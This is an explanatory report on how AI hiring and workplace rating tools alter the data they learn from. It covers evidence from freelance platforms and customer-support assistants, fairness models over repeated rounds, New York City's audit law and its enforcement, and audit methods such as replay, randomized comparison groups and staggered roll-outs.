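| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications from people never yet hired on the platform | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion for three more points of tailoring | About 5 percentage points | None detectable |

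In the later period, time spent on an application still predicted good work, but the text no longer showed who had spent that time. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were on average less tailored. A hiring tool trained on the earlier records would therefore favour tailored proposals even though tailoring had stopped predicting success. Rebalancing the skills, countries or groups in its data would not fix this, because the relationship between tailoring and success has changed.

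The completion figures are selective labels, because they exist only for applicants who were hired. Galdin and Silbert think this makes their estimates for the earlier period too low, because someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had other merits.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimated the effect of the writing tool the platform launched in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the study compared changes in how well workers tailored their letters over the same months, among 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actual use raised it by 1.31. Tailoring rose most among workers who had previously written generic letters.

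Across all 5.8 million applications in the researchers' sample, the link between tailoring and a callback, in which the employer contacts the applicant, weakened by 52% after the launch. It weakened by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters that applicants still wrote themselves. The link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the platform, became 22% stronger.

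The shift towards reputation could worsen the selective labels problem. Newcomers have no past work to show, and if employers choose fewer of them, the platform will record fewer of their outcomes. Cui and colleagues raise the concern that newcomers may lose out, but the effect on the data is an inference.

Employers adjusted within the first month. The link between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months and by 29% among the others. A fixed model would have kept scoring tailored letters higher until someone retrained it.

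It is less clear how much this harmed hiring. Galdin and Silbert estimated an economic model on the earlier data and simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. In the actual data, the share of jobs completed after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completion or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. But completion rates could have held steady even if the ability of hired workers fell, if AI also helped weaker programmers finish their work.

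Better writing is not always gaming. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which applicants who got writing help that did not use generative AI were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

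This evidence shows that the way people present themselves can change quickly and alter what the data mean, but not that a selection tool caused the change. Freelancer.com ranks applications mainly by reputation and past performance and ignores the proposal text, so applicants who took up the new writing tool were not adapting to a screening model. For an employer with a hiring tool, a change like this would be drift that the tool did not cause.

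### Screening models that prefer their own text

Applicants would have a reason to adapt to a screening tool that favoured a particular kind of writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested for this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Several language models wrote their own versions of each résumé and then judged between versions. With content quality held constant, the major models' bias towards their own text over the human version ranged from 67% to 82%.

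Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own text over that of LLaMA 3.3, while GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own text over that of other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

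The paper shows that applicants have an incentive to adapt, but no applicant in it does so. It suggests, only as a possibility, that repeated hiring could lock in the style a dominant model prefers. Selective labels would then reinforce the lock-in, because the firm would have little evidence on whether people who wrote without that model were any worse.

Employers can weaken a model's preference for its own text with simple changes. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text, cut the bias by between 17% and 63%. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so an employer would need to test whether these changes work on its current model.

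### An assistant that learned from the best agents

The most detailed evidence about workers comes from a tool that gives advice. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software firm. An AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its vendor built it on GPT-3, an early large language model, and trained it on past chats labelled with their results, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

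The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not solve more problems per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

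Lower-skilled agents also began to write more like higher-skilled ones. Some of this was probably real learning, so in Podimata's terms the tool seems to have changed something causal. When the system failed, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, though failures were rare and the estimates are noisy. The gains during failures came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely.

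*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a survey of 191 low-performing agents. About 77% agreed that the suggestions helped them work faster. This fits the American result, but the survey measured agents' opinions rather than their output.

Records from such a workplace are harder to use as training data for the assistant's next version. A top agent's chat used to show what that agent would write unaided. Now it may contain the model's own suggestions, but the vendor still gives it extra weight. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. The most skilled agents increased their use of them as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that with fewer original answers from the best agents, later versions may be worse at solving new problems.

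In a calculation for language models that learn from their own text, Hardt assumed that the human text stays the same. But here the agents' own writing moved towards the style the model had learned, so adding more chats by human agents would not fully restore the kind of data in the vendor's first training set.

A firm that trained a rating tool on these records would face a related difficulty. Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it solved 1.7, but the researchers estimate that the assistant added only 0.3 of that 0.8 difference. Much of the rest reflects who got access and how experienced they were. Agents with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant, so a model trained before the launch would underrate recent recruits who had the tool.

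The study is strong evidence that an AI tool can change the outcomes in a firm's data. It also found that fewer agents left after the launch, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed, so the mix of people in the records changed.

### Scores, promotions and repeated retraining

An assistant helps everyone who has it, whereas a rating tool affects workers through what managers do with the score. In the earlier performance example, managers trained a worker who had a high score, the training improved the worker's next review, and the tool, retrained on that review, gave the worker a higher score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that help can raise measured performance, but not that managers give help according to a score or that retraining then widens the gap between workers.

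The weakest agents gained most from the assistant. If training works the same way, a firm that reserves it for people with high scores will train those who benefit least, and its records will understate what the others could have achieved.

There is little direct evidence on how monitored workers adapt. Staff at the medical-device company padded their AI queries to reach a monthly target, which shows that workers will game a simple count but not how they respond to a model that rates them or recommends them for promotion. A model that combines many measures may be harder to game, but workers may also find it harder to tell which real improvements it would reward.

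The closest evidence across several model versions comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Agents who got the assistant later received a more recently updated model, and their gains in the first month were about the same as those of earlier users, with no sign of decline. But the test covers a short period. The share of a typical team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021, so the later versions probably had little text from assisted agents to learn from.

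In hiring, Li and colleagues also kept updating their résumé model, but they used past applications, so the model could not affect who applied or how. Neither study follows a deployed hiring or performance tool through repeated retraining while people respond to it, and neither do Goergen and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert, or Cui and colleagues. Support for the full loop, in which a tool changes how people behave and then learns from the change, therefore comes from theory and from separate evidence for some of its parts.

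### When one employer is small

There is a good argument that most employers can ignore much of this. Suppose a job seeker in group B sends 50 applications, one of them to the example firm, and normally hears back from one employer in ten. The expected number of replies is five. If the firm's tool now rejects everyone in group B, that number falls to 4.9. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, let alone stop applying or rewrite a résumé to suit that firm.

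Fybish and Susnjak use Hardt and colleagues' term "performative power" for a firm's ability to change people's behaviour through its predictions. A single small employer has almost no such power over the applicant pool, so the sensitivity in performative prediction theory, which measures how much the data change in response to the model, is close to zero. If applicants change anyway, something other than the employer's model is the cause, and retraining on recent applications is the right response.

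The argument is weaker when many employers use the same tool. If 25 of the 50 employers did so and the tool rejected the same people, those people could expect 2.5 replies instead of 5, which they would notice. Applicants may also react to AI screening in general. Goergen and colleagues told participants almost nothing about the assessor except that it was an AI, and that was enough to change their answers. Employers can therefore change the applicant pool together even if each one has a negligible effect.

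The size of the labour market also makes little difference inside a firm. An employee who misses a training place because of a low score usually cannot get one from another employer without changing jobs. Selective labels don't depend on market size either, since a firm has no reviews of the people it rejects.

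## Whether correcting the data once keeps outcomes fair

Article 10(2)(g) requires a provider to take suitable measures against the biases it finds. A provider might balance the groups in its training data, or adjust its tool until it passes a fairness test, before selling the tool. The tool's decisions then change people's skills, records and willingness to apply. The correction may lose its effect, and under some conditions it leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than before.

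### Four measures of fairness

Most fairness tests for selection tools compare a rate between groups.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people selected |
| Equal opportunity | The share selected among those who would succeed (the true positive rate) |
| Error-rate balance | The true positive rate, and also the share selected among those who would fail |
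| Predictive parity | The share who succeed among those selected |

A model trained on balanced data can still fail fairness measures, because it can learn to score one group lower. Each measure also describes a single round of decisions, so passing it once is little evidence that the model will pass in the next round.

### When a fairness rule helps and when it harms

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what a fairness rule does to the disadvantaged group after one round. Their main example is a bank that lends according to credit scores. A person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment raises the score by $c_+$ and default changes it by a negative amount $c_-$, so the expected change for a borrower is

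$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

People whom the bank rejects keep their scores. The bank's expected profit is calculated in the same way as a borrower's expected score change, but with the bank's own gain from a repayment and loss from a default. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. This is plausible because a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest on a repayment.

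The model also fits promotion to a harder job. Suppose success raises an employee's rating by 1 point and failure lowers it by 2, while the firm gains 1 from a success and loses 4 from a failure. Group B's members have these prospects:

| Members per 100 | Chance of success | Average rating change if promoted | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 70% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
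| 50 | 40% | −0.8 | −2 |

A firm that seeks only profit promotes the top 20 people in group B, which raises the group's total rating by 14 points. Promoting the next 30 as well brings the gain to its peak of 17 points, and each promotion after that reduces it by 0.8. If the firm promotes more than 54% of the group, B gains less than it would under the profit-seeking firm, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". Above 71%, B's total rating falls below its starting level, which they call "active harm". They plot a group's average change against its selection rate and call the result the outcome curve.

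In group A, 80% of members have a 90% chance of success and the rest have a 40% chance, so the profit-seeking firm promotes 80% of A and 20% of B. Demographic parity requires the firm to promote both groups at the same rate. The most profitable common rate depends on the size of group B.

| Group B's share of staff | Common promotion rate | Total change in B's ratings, per 100 members |
|---|---|---|
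| Under 20% | 80% | −7 |
| 20% to 50% | 50% | +17 |
| Over 50% | 20% | +14, the same as without the rule |

The same rule can therefore harm group B, help it as much as possible, or do nothing for it while cutting group A's promotions by three quarters. The effect of equal opportunity also depends on B's share of the staff. If B is 15% of the staff, equal opportunity leads the firm to promote half of B, which is the best rate for B. If B is 10%, the firm promotes 85% of B, which is even worse for B than the result under demographic parity. Liu and colleagues prove that neither measure is better in every setting. Equal opportunity can also lead an institution to select fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

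"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its theory on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the actual repayment rates of Black and white borrowers and assuming that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

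The harm comes from promoting people who really are likely to fail. If the firm underestimates group B, it promotes too few of them, and a rule that raises B's promotion rate is more likely to help. In the earlier hiring example, the firm underestimated B, which was as able as A but had a 40% success rate in an unlucky sample of 20. An employer therefore needs to know whether a gap in its records reflects a real difference in prospects, and selective labels make that hard to tell.

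### A temporary rule in the labour market

A real gap in qualifications between groups can result from earlier decisions. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models two groups with the same distribution of ability, whose members decide how much to invest in education before they look for a job. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work, and education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation. They therefore invest less, fewer of them become qualified, and the group's reputation stays poor. An employer that sets one standard for everybody preserves the gap, even though it treats people with equal education equally.

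Hu and Chen add a rule that employers must fill entry-level jobs from each group in proportion to its share of the population. Employers can then fill permanent jobs on past performance alone. To follow the rule, they set a lower education threshold for the disadvantaged group. More of its members are hired and do well, so the group's reputation improves and education becomes cheaper for the next generation. The groups' thresholds move closer together until the rule no longer affects hiring.

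They prove that this process ends in a single stable state in which both groups have the same reputation. If employers still want more skilled workers than they can find, some members of the disadvantaged group are better off than under group-blind hiring and nobody is worse off. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that both groups have equal ability and that every employer follows the rule. The rule is "temporary" only in that it stops mattering once the gap has closed, which may take generations. A vendor that balances the training data for one version of its tool does much less than this rule requires.

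### What the 2026 models add

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, extend the lending model to many rounds. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up close together, and define the price of fairness as the share of profit the decision-maker gives up in the worst case. In a single round the price can be close to 100%, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds it can be low if the decision-maker invests in people who lose it money now but are likely to improve. Jabbari and Wang prove this and support it with experiments on synthetic and credit data. In the promotion example, the people to invest in are the 30 members of B with a 70% chance of success. For an employer, this works only if they stay long enough to repay the cost.

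Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a decision-maker that uses past data to choose how much weight to give fairness. They find conditions under which a low weight is a mistake because, once decisions have changed the population, a higher one would have been at least as good for both the decision-maker and fairness. This holds when the aim is to improve the position of the worse-off group, and when accepting a borderline applicant rather than rejecting them lowers the average cost of dealing with that person later. The proof covers only one step of change in the population. In a simulation with 500,000 applicants drawn from credit data, every fairness weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was a mistake. This threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, depending on how much a repayment raised a person's score.

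The result is weaker when the aim is only to narrow the gap between groups, because a decision-maker can do that by rejecting more of the advantaged group. In the simulation of that case, the decision-maker's loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a decision-maker judged on accuracy can benefit when the people it accepts fail, because their scores drop and rejecting them next time counts as a correct decision. An employer's promotion tool could become more accurate for the same reason.

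Neither paper allows for people who stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census data. People applied more often if their group was wealthier or had recently received more loans. The lender was a learning algorithm that took people's responses into account when adjusting its policy. The table gives averages over ten runs.

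| What the lender pursued | Final wealth gap between men and women | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 million |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.44 million |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 47 | 4.91 million |

The lender in the second row soon met the equal-opportunity test, after which the penalty had almost no effect. Men started out wealthier, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Two other ways of pursuing equal opportunity ended with smaller average gaps, but the results varied widely between runs. These numbers depend on the behaviour the researchers programmed into the simulator.

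The same could happen at the example firm. In the fifth year, group B sends 300 of the 1,000 applications. If the firm hires 10% of each group, it satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it hires 30 people from B instead of the 50 it would have hired from an evenly split pool.

People may also change how much effort they make. Earlier research proved that error-rate balance (equal error rates across groups) and predictive parity (equal success rates among those selected from each group) generally cannot both hold if groups succeed at different rates. Suppose a tool selects 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would fail in both groups. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would succeed, then 80% of the people selected from group A succeed, but only 63% of those selected from group B.

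Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, escape this conflict by letting success rates respond to the tool. In their model, a person makes the effort to qualify if its cost is below

$$r\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

Let $r$ be the value of being selected, TPR the true positive rate, and FPR the share selected among those who do not qualify. Suppose costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for group A and 1 for group B. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and $r=1$, about 73% of A would qualify but 34% of B. To bring B up to 73% and satisfy both measures, $r$ would have to be 2.67 for B.

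Penn and Patty prove that unequal rewards are unavoidable when one group faces higher costs throughout. An employer that paid women and men differently for the same promotion would probably break equality law. The paper is entirely theoretical, but it shows that passing two statistical tests may require unequal treatment elsewhere.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two further papers, which found that models trained to be fair can become unfair once deployed. One, by Jin and colleagues, also proposes a training method that preserves fairness from one deployment to the next.

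### Fairness between updates in real systems

The best real-world evidence comes from property tax. Meng Liu's *Fairness Drift* (2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which used to value cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. The county introduced the same machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The system removed about half of the distortion in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs.

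Part of the southern distortion had corrected itself before the new system arrived. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth, while official values stayed the same for years at a time. The new system was then trained on data from this boom just as the boom stalled, and it set values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. Because the market alone changed fairness here, a vendor cannot assume that its correction will last, even if its tool has no influence on the data.

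*Applied and Filtered* (2026) offers evidence closer to hiring, from an independent audit of the semi-automated system at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. Fairness outcomes there also changed over time. Candidates, the labour market, the analysts' habits and the software can all change between audits, so comparing outcomes over time does not show how much of the change the system caused.

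### One correction compared with none

Balancing the training data cannot prevent discrimination on its own. It changes what a model learns at the start, but it does not determine how many people from each group an employer selects, what happens to them afterwards or who applies the following year. In the step example, two equally able groups stayed at scores of 0.2 and 0.8 although the data contained each group in the right proportion.

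One correction is often still better than none. Suppose the vendor overrides the mistaken 40% estimate for group B, and the firm hires 50 people from each group for one year. The firm then has as many new records for B as it would get from five years of the reserved places described earlier. If the tool strictly ranked the groups, though, the firm would probably still go back to hiring only from A.

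How long a correction lasts depends on what caused the gap. In the step example, one year of training moves the lower group to 0.8 permanently. If mentors instead give group B less time, B's score settles at 0.375 and A's at 0.6. If the vendor then raises B's score to 0.6 once, retraining brings it down to 0.42 the next year and 0.384 the year after. For a lasting correction, the firm would have to change how its mentors divide their time.

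The reply fails if the correction puts people into jobs where they are likely to fail, as demographic parity did when group B was a small minority. Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach: maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement within a limit on lost profit. In the promotion example, the firm would promote half of B, at a cost of 15 units of profit per 100 members. But it would need to know how likely people it has never promoted are to succeed.

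Correcting the data can also make a vendor check less carefully afterward. Palit and colleagues' lender lost almost all its incentive to treat men and women equally once it had passed its test. A vendor that files a good test result and stops checking would be in much the same position.

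## How to audit a tool that changes its own data

A vendor that keeps checking its tool usually does so with a snapshot, in which an auditor compares how different groups fared in the tool's decisions over some period. New York City requires these snapshots, so there is a public record of what they contain and how well the city enforces the requirement.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's rules limit the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.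 If recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview, for example, the employer needs no audit.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate among the groups being compared to get the impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. It selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool only assigns scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

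The law sets no pass mark, but auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8 because US agencies generally treat a lower figure as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

The data must normally come from the tool's actual use. Employers may pool their records, but an employer with its own records must contribute them to rely on the pooled audit. Test data are allowed only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit.

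An impact ratio is calculated without performance reviews, so selective labels cannot distort it. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the tool is right about the people it rejects. It also covers only those who applied, so the example firm could score a perfect 1.00 while group B's applications dwindled.

The ratio for scores can mislead even about the people who did apply. Suppose 250 of the firm's 500 applicants from each group score above the median, but the top 100 scores all belong to group A. The ratio is 1.00, but if the firm hires the top 100, it hires nobody from group B.

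Missing information about applicants adds to the uncertainty. In the city's example, another 250 people did not give their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool turned down, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to slightly under 0.80.

### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage job applications, much of it partly automated.

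Each employer decides whether its own tool falls within the definition, so this does not prove that most employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) named this situation and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found only 13 audit reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered, so the published figures may be better than typical ones.

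The later study concludes that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once an analyst allows for the missing demographic data. It also criticises unclear pooling of records and unsuitable use of test data. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old figures. For a tool that changes its data, this matters as much as the other problems. The researchers knew of no public archive kept by the city, so a trend over several years can disappear unless someone outside the company saves the pages.

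The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

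It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still describe the tool at only one point in time.

### Four million applications through one vendor

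Bommasani and colleagues studied the effects of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They had far better data than a public audit contains. Pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company had no right to edit or veto the results.

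The data look acceptable when pooled as in the city's example. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. But pooling can hide errors that run in opposite directions. Suppose two jobs each have 100 white and 100 Black applicants. A model for one job recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants, and a model for the other does the reverse. The pooled ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for the disfavoured group in each job is 0.67.

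The researchers therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions at once.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
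| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model before using it. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers think they undercounted the problem.

Testing each job separately requires more applicants than pooling the jobs. When a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the gap becomes statistically significant only with about 190 people in each group. A small employer could have a serious gap in one job and be unable to show it, which is the best argument for pooling. An auditor can report the pooled ratio beside the ratio for each job with enough applicants.

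The researchers then followed individual applicants. Pymetrics stores a person's gameplay for 330 days and reuses it for later applications, so one bad session can affect many applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got "do not recommend" from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The paper's baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and repeated rejection exceeded that baseline for every number of applications.

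For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline. The contrast is suggestive, but the economists had made their invented applicants about equally attractive, so there was little reason for any one of them to be rejected everywhere. Real applicants differ in suitability, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well they would have done the job. Some of the excess may reflect those differences rather than the shared vendor.

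Their most useful technique for auditors relies on a fixed model always giving the same answer to the same input. They sampled 1,000 applicants and had pymetrics run their stored gameplay through 495 models, including those for jobs the person had never applied for. This worked for 939 people, each of whom passed at least 52 models. In a more realistic version, each person could apply only to jobs linked through shared applicants to the ones they had actually applied for. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

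A replay like this is impossible with human recruiters, who may judge the same application differently on another day. But the replay assumes that people would have played the games the same way for any job, and it produces only recommendations, so it doesn't measure job performance.

### A CV sorter audited by its developers

An audit can also examine how a tool works internally. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for university jobs, offers to hiring committees. The tool sorts the CVs for one vacancy into a suggested reading order. Committee members mark some CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and a small model retrains after each mark. The tool deletes the model when the session ends and never learns from past hires, so selective labels cannot pass from one vacancy to the next.

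The team generated 300 artificial CVs for a real computer science vacancy, 75 at each of four quality levels. Half counted as relevant. A committee that read the CVs in the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile, close to the minimum possible, 47.5%. With an arbitrary order, it would have to read 95% of the pile.

The team then looked for ways this result might be wrong. The program that wrote the CVs had made the better ones longer, so sorting by length alone put all 75 top candidates first. The team generated a new set of CVs, all limited to 700 to 800 words. The tool still did well, needing 48.2% of the pile after 24 marks, but counting the conferences and journals named in the vacancy now sorted the CVs almost perfectly.

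The tool's suggestions for which CVs to mark next also created extra reading for the committee. It suggested the CVs for which its predictions were least certain, a standard way to train a model quickly, but most were irrelevant and members had to read them anyway. After 120 marks, members would have had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 69% if they had marked CVs at random and 65% if they had marked none. The developers replaced the method.

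Changing the name on a CV to suggest another gender or ethnic background moved its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, hardly more than changing the phone number did (0.5). That is reassuring about names, but the tool cannot calculate an impact ratio because it removes most identifying details, so the committee would have to calculate it.

The tests involved no human judgement, so they give no evidence of how committees respond to the order of the CVs. The developers intend the committee to read every CV, but the reading-depth figure is a saving only if members stop early, and then the applicants at the bottom are rejected without anyone reading their CVs.

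The tool showed users a score for how well it agreed with their marks. In simulations the score rose to 0.92 after 60 marks and fell to 0.87 after 120, while the quality of the ranking stayed the same. The model had become more confident, which pushed CVs across the fixed boundaries between levels. Someone using that score to monitor the tool over time would have wrongly reported that it had got worse.

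### Logging and replay

To study how the data change, an auditor needs a log of every decision, written at the time, with the date, the model version, the exact input the model received, the score, the cut-off, and whether a manager followed the recommendation. The employer later adds the outcome and any training the person received. The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which they can hardly do without such a log.

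With these records, an auditor can use replay to separate changes in the model from changes in the applicants. Suppose the example firm's tool sent 50% of group B's applicants to interview in the first year and 30% in the fifth. The vendor runs the first-year model on the fifth-year applications, and it passes 40%. Ten points of the fall are due to different applications and ten to a different model. (Running the fifth-year model on the first-year applications might split the fall a little differently.)

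Replay assumes that the old model still runs. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may lose access to it. Mohammadi and colleagues had to use a different model for their second set of CVs because the original was no longer available. The employer usually holds the outcomes and the vendor holds the models, so they have to cooperate. Even then, an auditor would need an experiment to find out why the applications changed.

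### A randomly selected comparison group

The simplest experiment is to withhold the tool's scores for a random group of people. For the performance tool, the firm would still score every employee but would hide the random group's scores from their managers. Nobody would lose anything they had before the firm bought the tool.

If managers act on the scores and 60% of employees with visible scores get good reviews, compared with 30% of those with hidden scores, the tool has raised the rate of good reviews by 30 points. Outside events, such as a good year for sales, affect both groups alike. The hidden scores also show how well the tool predicts when it cannot influence the result. In the earlier example of two equally able groups with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the area under the curve would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 among employees with hidden scores.

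The firm needs to assign people at random and review everybody. For an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, it needs about 40 people per group. For a 5-point effect, it needs nearly 1,600 per group, which is more than most employers can manage. A vendor could pool several clients if managers at each respond to the scores similarly.

The comparison also assumes that the tool does not affect people whose scores are hidden. If there are only ten training places and managers give them to high scorers, people with hidden scores get less training than they would have had without the tool, and the measured effect is too large.

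In hiring, the firm could let recruiters judge a random set of applications without the score. It would still have no performance reviews for the people the recruiters reject, unless it also hired some of them at random. This method also misses people who stop applying, because they react to the firm's reputation rather than to how it treats their own application.

### Staggered roll-out

An employer can measure a tool's effect on the whole applicant pool by introducing it in different places at different times. Suppose a firm with eight offices randomly picks four to start using the tool in January, and the other four start a year later. Over that year, group B's share of applications falls from 50% to 42% at the first four offices and from 50% to 47% at the others. The 3-point fall at the offices without the tool is probably due to outside forces, so the tool probably accounts for the remaining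 5 points of the fall at the first four.

The firm needs counts of applicants by group and office, beginning well before the first launch. It must assume that all the offices would have followed the same trend without the tool, and that applicants to one office do not hear much about another. Because everybody at one office shares the same local events, the firm must also treat this as a comparison of eight offices, even if thousands of people applied. With so few offices, it will be able to distinguish only a large effect from chance.

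A large employer could introduce the tool gradually across its own offices, and a vendor could do the same across its clients. Either has to plan this in advance, because the comparison ends when the last office adopts the tool. The study of customer support agents described earlier relied on a gradual introduction, although the firm had not designed it as an experiment.

### A test for drift that the model caused

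Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for data streams where nobody knows beforehand whether the model influences the incoming data. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary pattern.

In a hiring version, the vendor would divide applicants into bands by some feature, such as years of experience. The system would recommend everybody in one band and nobody in the next, regardless of merit, and after a fixed number of applicants it would swap which bands it recommended. The vendor would compare the first and last applicants in each period to see which kinds of people had become more common, and repeat this over many swaps. It would then test statistically whether the changes followed the pattern of recommendations. A recession could also change the mix of applicants, but that change would be unlikely to reverse with each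 swap.

In simulations with 100,000 cases, the test detected the effect more often when the effect was stronger and each period was longer, and less often when a normal model handled a larger share of the cases. When the model had no influence, the test raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, although its significance level was 1%.

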